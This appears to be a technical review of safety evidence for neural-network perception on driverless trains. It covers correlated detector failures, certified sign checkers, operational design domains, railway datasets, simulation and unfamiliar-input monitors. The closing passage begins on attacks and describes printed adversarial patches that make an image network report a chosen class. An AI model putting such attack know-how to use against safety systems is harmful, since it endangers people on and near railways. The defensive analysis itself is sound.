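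The target is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the limit for SIL 3. The stated justification is that a freight train endangers few people in a collision. The resulting rate is nearly 300 times lower than the target.

The intermediate figure in the paper for the hazard rate of a single module, 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, is wrong. The paper's own inputs give 2/24 × 0.0016 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, the value Peleska and colleagues print in their later report. The final rate does not depend on this figure. The printed range for a module is also odd. For channels that miss between 2% and 10%, multiplying the miss rates gives 0.0004 to 0.01, but the paper gives 0.0016 to 0.005.

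The same inputs give these rates for other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Hazard rate per hour | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| One module | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,300 times too high |
| Two modules, both must report clear | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | twice too high |
| Three modules, any two must report clear | 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ | six times too high |
| Three modules, all must report clear | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 300 times better |

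For majority voting to meet the target, each channel would have to miss no more than about 2.5%, a modest improvement on 4%. This assumes that multiplying the channels' miss rates is valid.

### If one miss in a hundred is shared

Suppose all three modules share 1% of their misses, perhaps because a person in dark clothes at dusk barely stands out from the ballast. The system then misses 0.01 × 0.0016 = 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ of obstacles, and the hazard rate becomes 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is thirteen times the target and almost 4,000 times the calculated value. The other 99% of misses contribute practically nothing. A fourth module with the same weakness would not help. To meet the target, the modules could share no more than about one in 1,300 of their misses.

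Whether the system meets the target also depends on how often obstacles occur. Two events a day is far more than the one obstacle per 1,000 hours used in earlier examples, partly because the figure includes spoilt pictures. At one event per 1,000 hours, the same shared misses would give 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is within the target, and the modules could share about 6% of their misses and still meet it. A developer with good evidence that obstacles are rare on a line therefore needs much less independence between the modules.

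EN 50129 does not accept this kind of multiplication for systematic faults, so Gleirscher and colleagues use ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that lets the assessment include errors left over from training. This makes the calculation admissible but does not show that the detectors' misses are unrelated.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether versions of a program fail independently when several teams write them without talking to each other, as software engineers had hoped. They ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated.

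*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. On a million inputs, 27 of the programs never failed, 20 failed between ten and a thousand times, and the worst failed 10,469 times. The programs again failed on the same inputs too often for their failures to be plausibly independent.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a program picked at random from all those that separate teams might write fails on input *x*. One program fails with the average probability E[θ]. Two programs fail on the same input with probability

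E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Unless all inputs are equally hard, two programs fail together more often than multiplying their failure probabilities predicts, even if the teams that wrote them never met.

This can greatly increase the freight train's hazard rate. Suppose each channel misses 1% of the easy obstacles, which make up 90% of the total, and 31% of the hard ones, which make up the other 10%. Each channel still misses 4% on average, but two channels both miss 0.97% of obstacles, rather than the 0.16% expected if their misses were independent overall. All six miss about 9 in 100,000, and at two events a day the hazard rate is 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 74 times the target. This happens even though the channels' misses are independent within each type of obstacle.

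Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model to programs developed by different methods. Their version replaces the variance with a covariance, which can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. When it is negative, the two channels fail together less often than independent channels would. This is a good argument for pairing a network with conventional image processing, as Gleirscher and colleagues do. It is a better argument for adding LiDAR or radar, because both channels in their module start from a camera image, and a grey figure on grey ballast is hard for either to detect.

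### Measured correlation between networks

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how far the errors of separately trained networks coincide. They use the correlation ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 if two networks always fail together. If two channels each miss a share *p* of obstacles, both miss

ρ*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*²

If two channels each miss 4% of obstacles and their errors are independent, both miss 0.16% of obstacles. A correlation of 0.01 between their errors raises this to only 0.20%, but a correlation of 0.25 raises it to 1.1%, and 0.6 raises it to 2.5%. At 0.6, the second channel catches fewer than half of the obstacles that the first one misses.

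The experiments used small networks that sorted handwritten letters and tiny colour photographs. Across all pairs of networks, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.74. Using separate training images lowered the correlation most, while using a different design or different starting values made almost no difference. Even when all three differed, the correlation was 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs, and statistical tests rejected independence every time.

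The errors coincided most where the networks were most confident. The correlation was 0.99 or higher in the eighth of the images with the most certain answers, and between 0.23 and 0.45 in the least certain eighth. A voter that treated low confidence as a warning would therefore tend to miss the errors that two networks share.

Gottschalk and colleagues also trained groups of five networks. Each network was wrong on about 9% of the letters, and all five were wrong on about 4%. If their errors had been unrelated, all five would have been wrong on about six letters in a million. Penalising shared errors during training helped only a little. A mild penalty on a pair of networks improved their joint accuracy by almost one percentage point, while an extreme one lowered the correlation below 0.3 but reduced the average accuracy from 91% to about 72%.

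Different views of the same object worked better. When each of five networks saw a three-dimensional digit from its own angle, the correlation between their errors was about 0.25. All five were still wrong at once on about 3% of the digits, compared with 0.1% if their errors had been unrelated. Gottschalk and colleagues warn that these toy images do not represent cameras, LiDAR and radar, which differ much more than five viewing angles do. Their results give a reason to measure the correlation in a railway system but do not predict its value.

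Redundancy reduces the testing a system needs only if there are reasons other than test results to believe that the detectors' errors are unrelated. At two events a day, the SIL 3 target allows 1.2 misses per million events, and testing the whole system directly would take about 2.5 million encounters without a miss. A few thousand encounters are enough to establish that one channel misses about 4%. But multiplying the miss rates of two redundant channels is justified only if the correlation between their errors is low enough, and showing that takes about as much data as the direct test.

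### Different sensors, one calibration

Physical differences between sensors are one reason to expect them to fail independently. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which classifies camera, LiDAR and radar faults, finds independence a reasonable assumption for isolated environmental effects, such as low sun that blinds the camera while the radar still measures distances. The assumption can fail if software freezes or delays the data before the system combines them. It can also fail if the calibration, the stored position and orientation of each sensor, is wrong. Every sensor then appears healthy, but the system locates objects incorrectly. An error of half a degree shifts the measured position of an object 300 m away by 2.6 m sideways, enough to make a person on the train's track appear to be beside it.

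The rule for combining sensors can also discard a correct measurement. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) describes simulated crashes with Openpilot, a driver-assistance system for cars. In one, the radar located the car ahead correctly, but the camera software detected it with only 49.9% confidence, and Openpilot ignored all vehicles ahead when that confidence was below 50%. In another, the camera overestimated the distance to the car ahead, and Openpilot selected the radar reading of a truck in the next lane because it matched the camera's estimate. A rule that lets any one sensor stop the vehicle would have prevented the first crash, but it would also cause more false alarms.

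### Comparing the pixels

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test of whether their channels are independent, based on a method that finds the pixels essential to a classification. Both channels process the same images in the same order, and the method produces a mask of the essential pixels for each image and channel. A chi-squared test, a standard test for whether two quantities are related, then compares the two series of masks. If they are related, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. If not, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the channels' misses are also unrelated and multiply their probabilities.

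That conclusion does not follow. One channel might recognise people by their legs and the other by their head and shoulders. Their masks would differ, but both might still miss a person under a dark blanket. The test could also reject a good pair of channels. When a person stands on the left of the picture, two channels that work properly both rely on pixels there, so their masks are related.

Counting the obstacles that both channels miss is simpler and more relevant. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles, both would miss about 16 of 10,000 independent obstacle images if their misses were unrelated, and about 112 if the misses had a correlation of 0.25. A developer could easily detect such strong dependence. But misses that three modules share at the 1% level occur only once in 62,500 events, so they would probably not appear in that sample.

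Gleirscher and colleagues treat weather separately, since fog or snow can impair every camera at once. They expect a camera channel to detect when successive images are identical and shapeless, as in fog, or look like random noise, as in heavy snow. Detection by one channel is enough to stop the train. Such detection is plausible in dense fog. In thin haze, however, nearby masts and rails may still be visible while a person 300 m away is not, and the images would show neither sign.

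### Checking a sign by its shape

Certified control is a possible safeguard besides a second detector. The trained network has to supply evidence for its result, and a much simpler program checks that evidence. The checker needs no camera or network of its own, so engineers can examine it by conventional methods. Researchers first tried certified control on lane markings for cars. In the German project KI-LOK, Roßbach and Leuschel tried it on railway signs (*Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, 2023) and repeated the work with more images in a paper of the same title (2025).

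The study uses three German signs for shunting yards, Sh 0, Sh 1 and Wn 7. Sh 0 means stop, and the other two permit movement. All three contain a pair of similar half-discs, set at 0°, 45° or 90° depending on the sign. YOLOv8, a widely used type of network, finds the signs. Its certificate consists of the image, the name of the sign and the box around it.

The checker cuts out the box, converts it to grey and traces the outlines in it. It accepts the sign if it finds two separate outlines of suitable size whose areas differ by no more than 20% and whose angles are similar and within 18° of the angle expected for that sign. This takes 0.7 milliseconds, less than the network needs.

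The 2025 test had 74,935 signs, which the researchers distorted in various ways and pasted onto pictures taken from a driver's cab. The last column below is the number of correct detections divided by the total number of signs in the test.

| Network | Wrong detections, before and after checking | Correct detections, before and after | Share of all signs, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 million parameters | 17,440 → 1 | 40,563 → 32,902 | 54% → 44% |
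| 11.2 million | 3,044 → 1 | 49,052 → 39,843 | 65% → 53% |
| 25.9 million | 10,135 → 0 | 41,598 → 37,793 | 56% → 50% |

The checker removes almost all wrong detections, but also 9% to 19% of the correct ones. The recall published in the 2025 version understates this loss because it leaves out the signs that the checker rejected. For the smallest network, it falls only from 71% to 66%. The 2023 version counted all signs and reported a fall from 58% to 50%. The 2025 version also reports that the smallest network's F-score, which combines precision and recall, rises from 0.70 to 0.79, but it stays at 0.61 when all signs are counted.

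These percentages don't indicate performance on a real line, because the researchers deliberately made the images difficult to provoke mistakes. The drop in wrong detections is the useful result, since a false "track free" sign could send a locomotive past a stop signal. The checker catches nearly all such errors, and nobody has to understand the network to use it.

The checker's guarantee is narrow, though. Engineers could prove that it applies its rules correctly, but Roßbach and Leuschel have not yet done so, and the proof would depend on widely used outline-tracing software that nobody has formally verified. Even a correct checker shows only that the box contains two half-discs at the right angle, not that the sign applies to the train's own track, and it has nothing to check when the network misses a sign altogether.

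One of the printed rules may also be unsuitable for stop signs, which the train must not ignore. It allows the angles of the two outlines to differ by at most 20% of the angle itself. At 45° the outlines can differ by 9°, but outlines at 5° and 7° fail. The rule is therefore strictest for stop signs, whose outlines are near 0°.

### A map that knows where the signals are

Rejected stop signs caused problems when the KI-LOK team combined its components. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) starts from a model of a shunting yard in the B method, which railways have used for decades. Engineers describe a system's states and permitted steps in mathematical logic, and can then prove that no sequence of steps leads to a dangerous state. The team had already verified the steering software this way, assuming that perception never makes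 a mistake. Peleska and colleagues also separate perception from control, confining trained networks to perception so that existing standards can cover most of the other control software. On that basis, they consider driverless freight trains and metros certifiable, but not high-speed passenger trains.

To see what happens when perception makes mistakes, Gruteser and colleagues connected the formal model to a real network and the sign checker. At each step, the simulation picked a video image that matched the train's position and the signals' states, and gave it to the network. Then either the train moved forward or something in the yard changed, such as a signal.

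They also added a "safety shield", a rule based on a map of the signals. It ignores detections where the map has no signal, and it blocks the train if the network finds no signal where the map has one. The map provides a different kind of redundancy from a second camera because darkness and snow do not affect it. But the map can be out of date, and the train has to know its own position to use it.

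Each combination ran 500 times. The table gives the share of runs without a dangerous situation and the average distance travelled, in the simulation's own units.

| | Without the map | With the map |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 100% safe, distance 6 | 82.8% safe, distance 248 |
| Checker for all signs except stop | 100% safe, distance 6 | 80.4% safe, distance 247 |
| Checker for all signs | 63.2% safe, distance 221 | 63.0% safe, distance 217 |

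The two results of 100% are worthless, because the network reported false stop signals so often that the train hardly moved. With the map alone, the train went much further and 82.8% of the runs were safe. Adding the checker for all signs reduced the share of safe runs to 63.0%, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

The team found the cause by replaying runs. The network correctly detected a signal that permitted movement. When the signal changed back to stop, the network detected the change, but the checker rejected the detection. The shield did not intervene because the train had already detected the signal marked on the map, and the train ran past it. Although each safeguard worked as designed, the combination was more dangerous than the map alone.

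Exempting stop signals from the check brought the share of safe runs back to 80.4%, which is not clearly different from the result without a checker. This suggests that, in general, a checker should be able to veto a result that lets the train move but not one that stops it. Even with the exemption, about one run in five ended in a dangerous situation, which is far too many. The simulation also used still images from videos rather than continuous journeys, so it is better at exposing design errors like this one than at estimating how often they would occur on a real line.

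### What a checker could verify about an obstacle

A checker can use a sign's known shape, meaning and, usually, location. Obstacles are harder to check because no short list of rules describes them all, and no map shows where the next one will be. An obstacle may be a person, a sofa or half a tree. A checker that confirmed only familiar shapes would reject unfamiliar obstacles that the network had correctly detected.

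Checking a "track clear" result is more useful, because that result lets the train proceed. Roßbach and Leuschel give a track free of objects for 100 m as an example of a requirement that a certificate could meet. The perception system might supply LiDAR measurements that show both rails and the ballast between them, without a gap, up to the stated distance. A simple program could then check the geometry without having to recognize people, and the certificate would fail if anything solid hid part of the track.

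Snow or tall grass would make such a checker reject a clear track. It would miss a person about to step onto the rails, because that person would not yet hide any of them. Its tolerances would have to distinguish a person lying flat from uneven ballast, and it could not check track beyond the LiDAR's range. In 2023 Roßbach and Leuschel planned to examine obstacle detection with LiDAR and radar, but two years later they still left other objects to future work.

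A map can also help. If the camera fails to find a signal mast that should be visible 300 m ahead, it would probably miss a person there too, so the train can slow down until it can stop within the distance at which the camera still recognises such landmarks. This check would catch a dirty lens or thin haze that the fog check misses, but it would not reveal that a network which detects masts well has never learnt to recognise a person lying down.

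## How is performance shown across weather, light, places and rare objects?

A good average can hide failures in particular conditions, so developers need separate evidence for each combination of conditions in which the train will run. Public railway images cover very few of these combinations, and nobody can show that a list of conditions is complete.

### Putting a line into words

An operational design domain (ODD) for a rail line first describes fixed features, such as speed limits, curves, slopes, tunnels, stations and level crossings. It then sets limits for conditions that change, including light, weather, season and anything that might be on the track. DIN DKE SPEC 99004 is the German specification for defining an ODD.

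A limit is useful only if somebody can check it while the train is running. An on-board computer can check "visibility of at least 500 m" if the train or the control centre can measure visibility, but "no dense fog" gives it no value to compare with a measurement.

Deutsche Bahn and the French operator SNCF have listed changing conditions for the Data Factory, a system for collecting and labelling railway recordings, simulating rare events and training neural networks. The Data Factory is part of R2DATO, a Europe's Rail project on automated trains. *Complete Data Annotation* (Neumaier, Köppel and colleagues, 2025) names 46 conditions, from rain and sun glare to insects on the lens and the sudden change of light at a tunnel exit. Deutsche Bahn can already search its recordings by such conditions because its software matches the train's position with weather data.

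Even this list has gaps. For example, it includes dirt on the lens but not a cracked lens. A cracked lens is easy to add, but no calculation can show what else is missing. A list written in 2010 would probably not have included electric scooters. Conditions can also occur together, and the 46 on the list form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three. Many of these combinations are impossible, such as night with daylight, but others, such as low sun and wet rails, are worse than either condition alone.

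Neumaier, Eiselein and colleagues (2025), in *Development of Data-Factory toolchain and perform ML/AI model training*, recommend working through scenarios one by one and varying the weather, the objects and their positions in each. They admit that the number of scenarios is vast and that there is no settled way to choose test cases within and across them, and they want developers to work one out with the authorities.

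*Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025) contrasts the ODD, which lists the hazards a system can handle, with an "operational domain model", which lists the hazards any system would meet on a particular route. Developers can compare the two to find hazards on the route that the system cannot handle. This is more practical for trains than for cars because the tracks, signals and bridges on a route rarely change. The comparison still cannot reveal a hazard that nobody on that route has met or thought of.

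### A person lying on the track on a rainy night

The table describes one micro-ODD, the kind of small sub-domain that Schleiss and colleagues proposed, with values invented for illustration.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Object | An adult lying across the train's own track |
| Place | Straight, unlit open line |
| Light and weather | Night, steady rain, only the train's headlights |
| Speed | Up to 40 km/h |
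| Requirement | Detect the person at 110 m or more, with at most 1% missed |
| Training data | Many people in different clothes and positions, on several rainy nights and at several places |
| Test data | Other people, nights and places, with 299 approaches if the test allows no miss |

The 110 m consists of 88 m for braking at 0.7 m/s² and 22 m travelled during a two-second delay. Training and test recordings must come from different nights and places, because neighbouring frames from one recording are almost identical.

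Once the requirement is written down, a developer can rule out some equipment before recording any images. In the camera that Tagiew and colleagues used, which has a field of view 85.7° wide, a person lying down, 1.7 m long and 0.3 m high, would be 16 pixels wide and 3 pixels high at 110 m. Making the person 20 pixels high would require narrowing the field of view to about 15°.

### What the public collections contain

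Tagiew and colleagues found only seven open datasets with labelled people, from 2019 to 2023, and called all of them relatively small. Six were recorded from the front of trains and one from a car on tram tracks. The table compares OSDaR23, the best-documented of the seven, with two newer datasets, including one described in *Release of the Open-Data-Set* (Neumaier, Köppel and colleagues, 2026).

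| Collection | Size | Sensors | Place and time | Thin or absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSDaR23 | 1,534 frames in 45 scenes | Six colour and three infrared cameras, LiDAR, radar | Hamburg | People lying down, small or distant objects |
| RailGoerl24 | 12,205 frames in 61 sequences | One colour camera | Görlitz test centre, one day in April 2024 | Night, trains moving towards people, bicycles |
| Data Factory | Eight real scenes, four simulated obstacles | Colour cameras and LiDAR, plus infrared in the German scenes | Germany in 2022, France in 2024 | Fog, real obstacles on the train's own track |

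RailGoerl24 has the widest range of people. Its 33,556 bounding boxes mark children, elderly people, people with a walking disability, a person lying on the rails and a person in a kangaroo costume. The train always moved away from the actors for their safety, so software that tracks movement from frame to frame cannot learn from the sequences how a person looks as the train approaches. The 61 sequences are also far fewer than 299, even if each counts as a separate encounter.

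None of the three collections includes a person lying on the track on a rainy night. Only RailGoerl24 has people lying down, and it has no night recordings. The Data Factory has one night scene, at a lit station, and its rainy scenes were all filmed by day. *TWIST* (Ali, Stenger and colleagues, 2026) provides images from several seasons, with rain, snow, fog and darkness, but they are meant for detecting trains, not people.

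A dataset can score well on general quality and still lack images of difficult conditions. SNCF built a tool that rates datasets from 1 to 5 for AI readiness, based on the completeness of their descriptions, labels, licences and range of conditions. OSDaR23 scored 5, but Neumaier and colleagues, who trained on OSDaR23 and RailGoerl24, reported a clear lack of images with heavy rain, dense fog or direct sun at sunrise and sunset. A developer could sensibly use the score to choose a dataset for research, but not as evidence that the dataset covers an operational design domain (ODD).

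### How the Data Factory labelled its scenes

Software proposes labels, and people then correct them. The labels are boxes in the camera images and three-dimensional boxes in the LiDAR data, and each object keeps the same identity across sensors and over time. Annotators can also record whether a person is standing or walking and how much of an object is hidden.

In the 2026 release, Neumaier and colleagues also propose automatic checks. One would flag an object whose LiDAR box, projected into the image, overlaps the image label too little. Another would flag an object that jumps more than 5 m in a tenth of a second. They present these checks as recommendations, and the partners do not claim to have run the whole procedure on the published data. This matters for testing because if the annotators and the detector both overlook a person, the test does not count a miss.

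Several of the eight real scenes were recorded close together in time, which limits their variety. Two of the four German scenes come from the same recording and start 36 seconds apart. Both contain 58 labelled tracks, 40 overhead-line poles and 25 signals, so they probably show the same station. The French scenes were all recorded within 40 minutes on one June day, with raindrops on the lens. They are useful material on wet lenses but cover only one spell of rain.

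The number of frames is unclear because the release gives about 207 for both countries together but 240 for the German scenes alone. The figure of 240 fits about 51 seconds of recording at 4.67 frames a second, while 207 fits the 2025 count of about 106 German and 101 French frames.

The German scenes contain 93 different people and 13 trains, but only one bicycle and one pram. The published counts include no animals, although SNCF reports that regional trains in France hit wild animals every day.

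### Training gains that did not carry over

Neumaier and colleagues started with Faster R-CNN, a 2015 detector design, already trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They trained one copy further on OSDaR23, holding back seven of its 45 scenes for testing, and another on RailGoerl24, holding back twelve of its 61.

The results are given as average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that summarises the trade-off between misses and false alarms across all detection thresholds. Further training improved the score by about 180% on the scenes held back from each collection, when a detection counted as correct only if its box closely matched the label.

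In 2026 they added a test on the new German recordings. The second column below shows the average score across ten minimum levels of overlap between the boxes, from 50% to 95%. The third shows the score at the 50% minimum only.

| Detector | People, all overlaps | People, 50% overlap | Trains, all overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs only | 0.345 | 0.617 | 0.000 |
| Further training on OSDaR23 | 0.281 | 0.437 | 0.027 |
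| Further training on RailGoerl24 | 0.356 | 0.596 | not tested |

Most of the gain disappeared. Training on OSDaR23 made the detector worse at finding people, and training on RailGoerl24 improved the overall score by only 0.011, which could be chance with 93 people in four scenes. Both specialised detectors did worse than the original at 50% overlap, which is more relevant to braking because detecting a person matters more than drawing the box precisely.

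Neumaier and colleagues stress that the detector found trains only after further training. The trains were mostly far away in the dark and looked different from those in OSDaR23. A score of 0.027 shows that the network had learnt something relevant, but it is far too low for any safety function.

All three detectors scored 0.000 on small objects (those covering fewer than 1,024 pixels). A standing person whose bounding box is 40% as wide as it is high falls below that limit when the box is about 50 pixels high. In the Görlitz camera, a person appears this small at about 37 m, so almost every distance that matters for braking is in the range where these detectors failed.

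Even at its most sensitive setting, the detector trained on RailGoerl24 reached a recall of only about 0.7, missing about 30% of the labelled people. This miss rate cannot be compared directly with the safe.trAIn project's 1% target, because it counts people in single images, including those on platforms. A system that tracked people over many frames and also used LiDAR should do better, and newer detector designs probably would too. The experiment was meant to try out the Data Factory's tools, not to build the best detector. Still, the detector did worse on new recordings than on familiar ones, so developers who test only on held-back scenes from the same collection may overestimate how well their detectors will perform elsewhere.

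The original detector missed a bicycle on the rails, and Neumaier and colleagues suspect that it had learnt to expect bicycles on roads or next to people. Training on RailGoerl24 improved its score for bicycles greatly. But only two sequences in that collection show a bicycle, and they differ little except that it stands on the track in one and lies on it in the other. One sequence was used for training and the other for testing, so the improvement is weak evidence that the detector would find bicycles elsewhere. On the new recordings, both versions scored zero for bicycles, but there were only two examples.

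*Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* reports that a current type of detector trained on OSDaR23 produced no valid detection of green British signals from 400 m. Drivers in Britain need to see a signal four to eight seconds before passing it, or 220 to 440 m away at 125 mph. The paper calls this a minimal check and does not give the number of images. The failure could come from the distance, the unfamiliar British signals or both, since OSDaR23 was made mainly for obstacles and tracks in Germany.

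### Simulating what nobody can film

Railways cannot put a person in front of a moving train to get an image, and they rarely have pictures of unusual accidents. SNCF's incident reports from the Paris region describe refrigerators, shopping trolleys and pallets on the track, but only in words. Neumaier, Garcia Olivares and colleagues (2025), in *Perform simulation with initial implementation of the Data Factory*, used such reports and press accounts to list rare hazards, including a fallen tree, a broken overhead wire, a forklift truck, rocks, a car hanging from a bridge and iron rods that somebody had attached to the overhead line. They also discussed a giraffe escaped from a zoo, because SNCF wants evidence that a system could detect any object, however unlikely.

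They then built a virtual copy of a suburban line in Hamburg, placed a French train on it and simulated three cameras and a LiDAR. The four published obstacles are a van, a shopping trolley, a rock and a stack of pallets. Each run lasts 30 seconds. The software sets the obstacle's exact position, so it can generate the labels automatically.

The obstacles never move, because animating them would have required more computing power and modelling. The team also reduced the sensor resolution to save computing power, a serious compromise when a distant person covers only a few pixels. The team left rain and fog for future work. It had not yet compared the simulated data with real recordings, so it is premature to call the simulated data a "reliable substitute" for real data.

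SNCF also tried to make simulated scenes look more realistic. One method, CycleGAN, learns the visual style of one set of images and applies it to another, without needing matched pairs. It can make a clean computer graphic look like a photograph taken on a wet winter morning. Other methods restyled whole videos, but only up to eight seconds long. Restyling can also damage a test image. If it blurs a rock into the ballast or replaces it with a shadow, the image is still labelled as containing a rock, and the test wrongly counts a miss against the detector.

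### Measuring the gap between synthetic and real images

A picture can look convincing to a person and still differ from a photograph in ways that affect a network, for example in its noise or the sharpness of its edges. One common measure therefore uses another trained network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called features, and compares the two collections. If *μ* is the average of the features and *Σ* describes how they vary together, the distance between real images (r) and synthetic ones (s) is

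|*μ*ᵣ − *μ*ₛ|² + Tr(*Σ*ᵣ + *Σ*ₛ − 2(*Σ*ᵣ*Σ*ₛ)^½)

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix. The result is zero if both collections have the same averages and variation. It describes whole collections, so a simulator could achieve a small distance with realistic stations and trees while its people looked like mannequins.

For training, it matters more whether synthetic images improve a network's performance on real ones. A developer can train one network on real images, another on synthetic images and a third on both, then test all three on the same real recordings. The gap is the difference in their scores. Neumaier and colleagues propose a related comparison that runs existing detectors on real, synthetic and restyled images. SNCF made a rough first attempt but published no figures.

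Simulation can serve as safety evidence only if the detector fails in the same situations in the simulator as on the track. Suppose a team films 1,000 approaches to a dummy and recreates each one in the simulator, and the detector misses the dummy in 40 of the filmed approaches and 40 of the simulated ones. If they are the same 40, the simulator predicts failures well. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, only one or two approaches will appear in both, and the simulator cannot show which real situations are dangerous, even though the overall miss rates match.

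### Adding fog, blur and darkness to real images

Developers can also take a real photograph and make it worse. This allows a direct comparison, because the person, the place and the camera stay the same. For fog, a standard formula gives the new brightness *I* of each pixel from its old brightness *J* and the brightness of the fog *A*:

*I* = *Jt* + *A*(1 − *t*), with *t* = e^(−*βd*)

Here *d* is the distance to the object in that pixel, and *β* is about 3 divided by the visibility. With a visibility of 500 m, a person at 60 m keeps 70% of their contrast with the background, while a person at 240 m keeps 24%. The program therefore needs a distance for each pixel, for instance from LiDAR. A uniform grey layer would make near objects too faint or distant ones too clear.

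A program can imitate darkness by reducing the brightness and adding sensor noise, and blur by spreading each point over its neighbours. These changes are easy to produce but leave out parts of the real conditions. Real night scenes also contain headlights, reflections and deep shadows, and raindrops on a lens distort some parts of the image while leaving others sharp. Developers could use the French scenes in the Data Factory, which include real raindrops, to check whether artificial raindrops cause the same errors.

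Studies usually report the share of its original score that a detector keeps when conditions change. In a 2019 study by Michaelis and colleagues, standard detectors kept about 30% to 60% of their scores when the researchers added effects such as noise, blur, snow and fog to everyday and street photographs. The detectors included Faster R-CNN, which the Data Factory later used. Newer networks may be more robust, but the loss was large enough that developers should measure it for each detector.

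For a safety argument, the strength of each effect should be given in physical units. A curve showing how many people the detector finds at each distance when visibility is 1,000, 500 or 200 m can support a speed limit, but a score for "fog level 3" cannot. The curve can also show where the ODD should end. A few real foggy recordings are needed to check it. The artificial changes follow a fixed recipe, whereas an attacker would search for the most harmful change.

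### Noticing that an image is unfamiliar

Because the list of conditions will never be complete, the train also needs to detect when an image differs from those used in training. The simplest method is to treat low confidence from the network as a warning. This often fails, because a network can be very confident about something that was not in its training data. It is trained to tell known classes apart, and this doesn't require it to have low confidence on unknown ones.

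The energy score uses more of the network's output than confidence does. Before a classifier calculates its confidence, it produces a raw score *f* for each class. The energy is −ln(e^*f*₁ + e^*f*₂ + …), which is high if all the raw scores are low. Confidence doesn't show whether they are all low, because it depends only on the differences between them. Raw scores of 10 and 8 give the same confidence as 2 and 0, but energies of about −10.1 and −2.1.

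Other methods record the network's internal features for the training images. They then measure how far a new image's features are from these, adjusting for how much each feature normally varies.

Each method needs a threshold for accepting an image as familiar. In a 2020 comparison on small photographs, Liu and colleagues set it so that 95% of familiar images were accepted. With that setting, the confidence method also accepted 51% of unfamiliar images on average, and the energy score accepted 33%. Such a monitor can therefore miss a large share of unfamiliar images, although these results do not come from railway data.

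The other 5% would also produce 4,500 false warnings an hour at 25 frames a second. Requiring several warnings in a row would help only partly, since an odd but harmless shadow can last for seconds.

Object detectors usually score only the objects they propose. If a detector mistakes a sofa on the track for background, it produces no box whose confidence or energy a monitor could check. A score for the whole image may not help either, since the sofa covers very few pixels and everything around it looks normal.

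A separate network could look for anything unusual on the track. Neumaier and colleagues prefer detectors for specific classes, because each class has clear requirements and suitable data, and because a general detector needs more training images. These are good reasons to use class-specific detectors for people, cars and trees, but such detectors do not cover objects outside their classes, such as a sofa. A system therefore also needs to check that the track itself is clear, for example with the LiDAR check suggested by Roßbach and Leuschel's example.

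### Slow changes over months

Some changes are too gradual to make any single image look strange, such as a lens getting scratched, bushes growing, or a new type of safety jacket replacing the old one. This is called drift, and it is why EPSF wants applicants to monitor accuracy in service. A monitor can compare this month's images with those from the approval tests, using the same features as before. This comparison shows that the images have changed, but not whether the change matters. For example, autumn leaves alter thousands of images without necessarily hiding anyone.

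The mapped masts that can reveal haze on a single journey also provide a better test for drift. Suppose a train passes 500 masts on each trip and normally detects 490 of them (98%) at the required distance. If the misses are independent, that number would usually vary by about three by chance, so a fall to 475 would stand out after a single trip. In practice, misses cluster, for instance in one foggy valley, so an operator would compare several trips in similar weather.

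If performance drops on one train, the cause is probably its camera, and cleaning or replacing the lens may be enough. If it drops across the whole fleet on the same stretch, the line has probably changed. To notice a decline only in detecting people, such as one caused by the new jackets, operators would have to review a sample of recordings by hand or repeat some of the staged tests.

### What the train should do with a warning

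How the train should react depends on what the monitor finds. If there is an unknown solid object on its own track, the train should sound the horn and brake, in line with the cautious default that Europe's Rail suggests. If the whole image is hazy, an emergency stop is usually excessive, and the train can slow down to suit the shorter detection range. If there is no usable image, the train has to stop and wait for the control centre.

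If fog cuts the detection range from 250 m to 60 m, the safe speed drops from 67 to 33 km/h. A train braking at 0.7 m/s² takes nearly 14 seconds and 190 m to slow down that much, and until then it is moving too fast to stop for a person who appears at the limit of its detection range. The monitor therefore has to react before the train enters the fog, or the control centre has to lower the speed in advance, using weather reports and warnings from earlier trains.

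When drift appears, the operator must decide how to run the whole fleet until it finds the cause. It can lower the speed limit or stop driverless running in the affected conditions. Retraining the network on recent images may restore its accuracy, but the operator must then test it again in all the other conditions too.

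## Can it withstand deliberate interference?

An attacker can keep searching for a disturbance that makes the perception system fail, whereas fog, worn lenses and unfamiliar objects cause errors by accident. Test runs with ordinary obstacles in ordinary weather therefore give little evidence of how well the system would withstand an attack. Developers also need attack experiments and mathematical guarantees, and they have to protect the system's computers and data like the rest of the train's control equipment.

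### Ways to reach a perception system

An attacker can change what a train's cameras record without touching the train. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) introduced a printed pattern that makes a network report a class the attacker chooses. The pattern is in plain view, and it works because the network responds to it far more strongly than to anything else in the picture. Its designer does not need to know the scene, lighting, camera angle or even the type of network, so other people can download and print the pattern.

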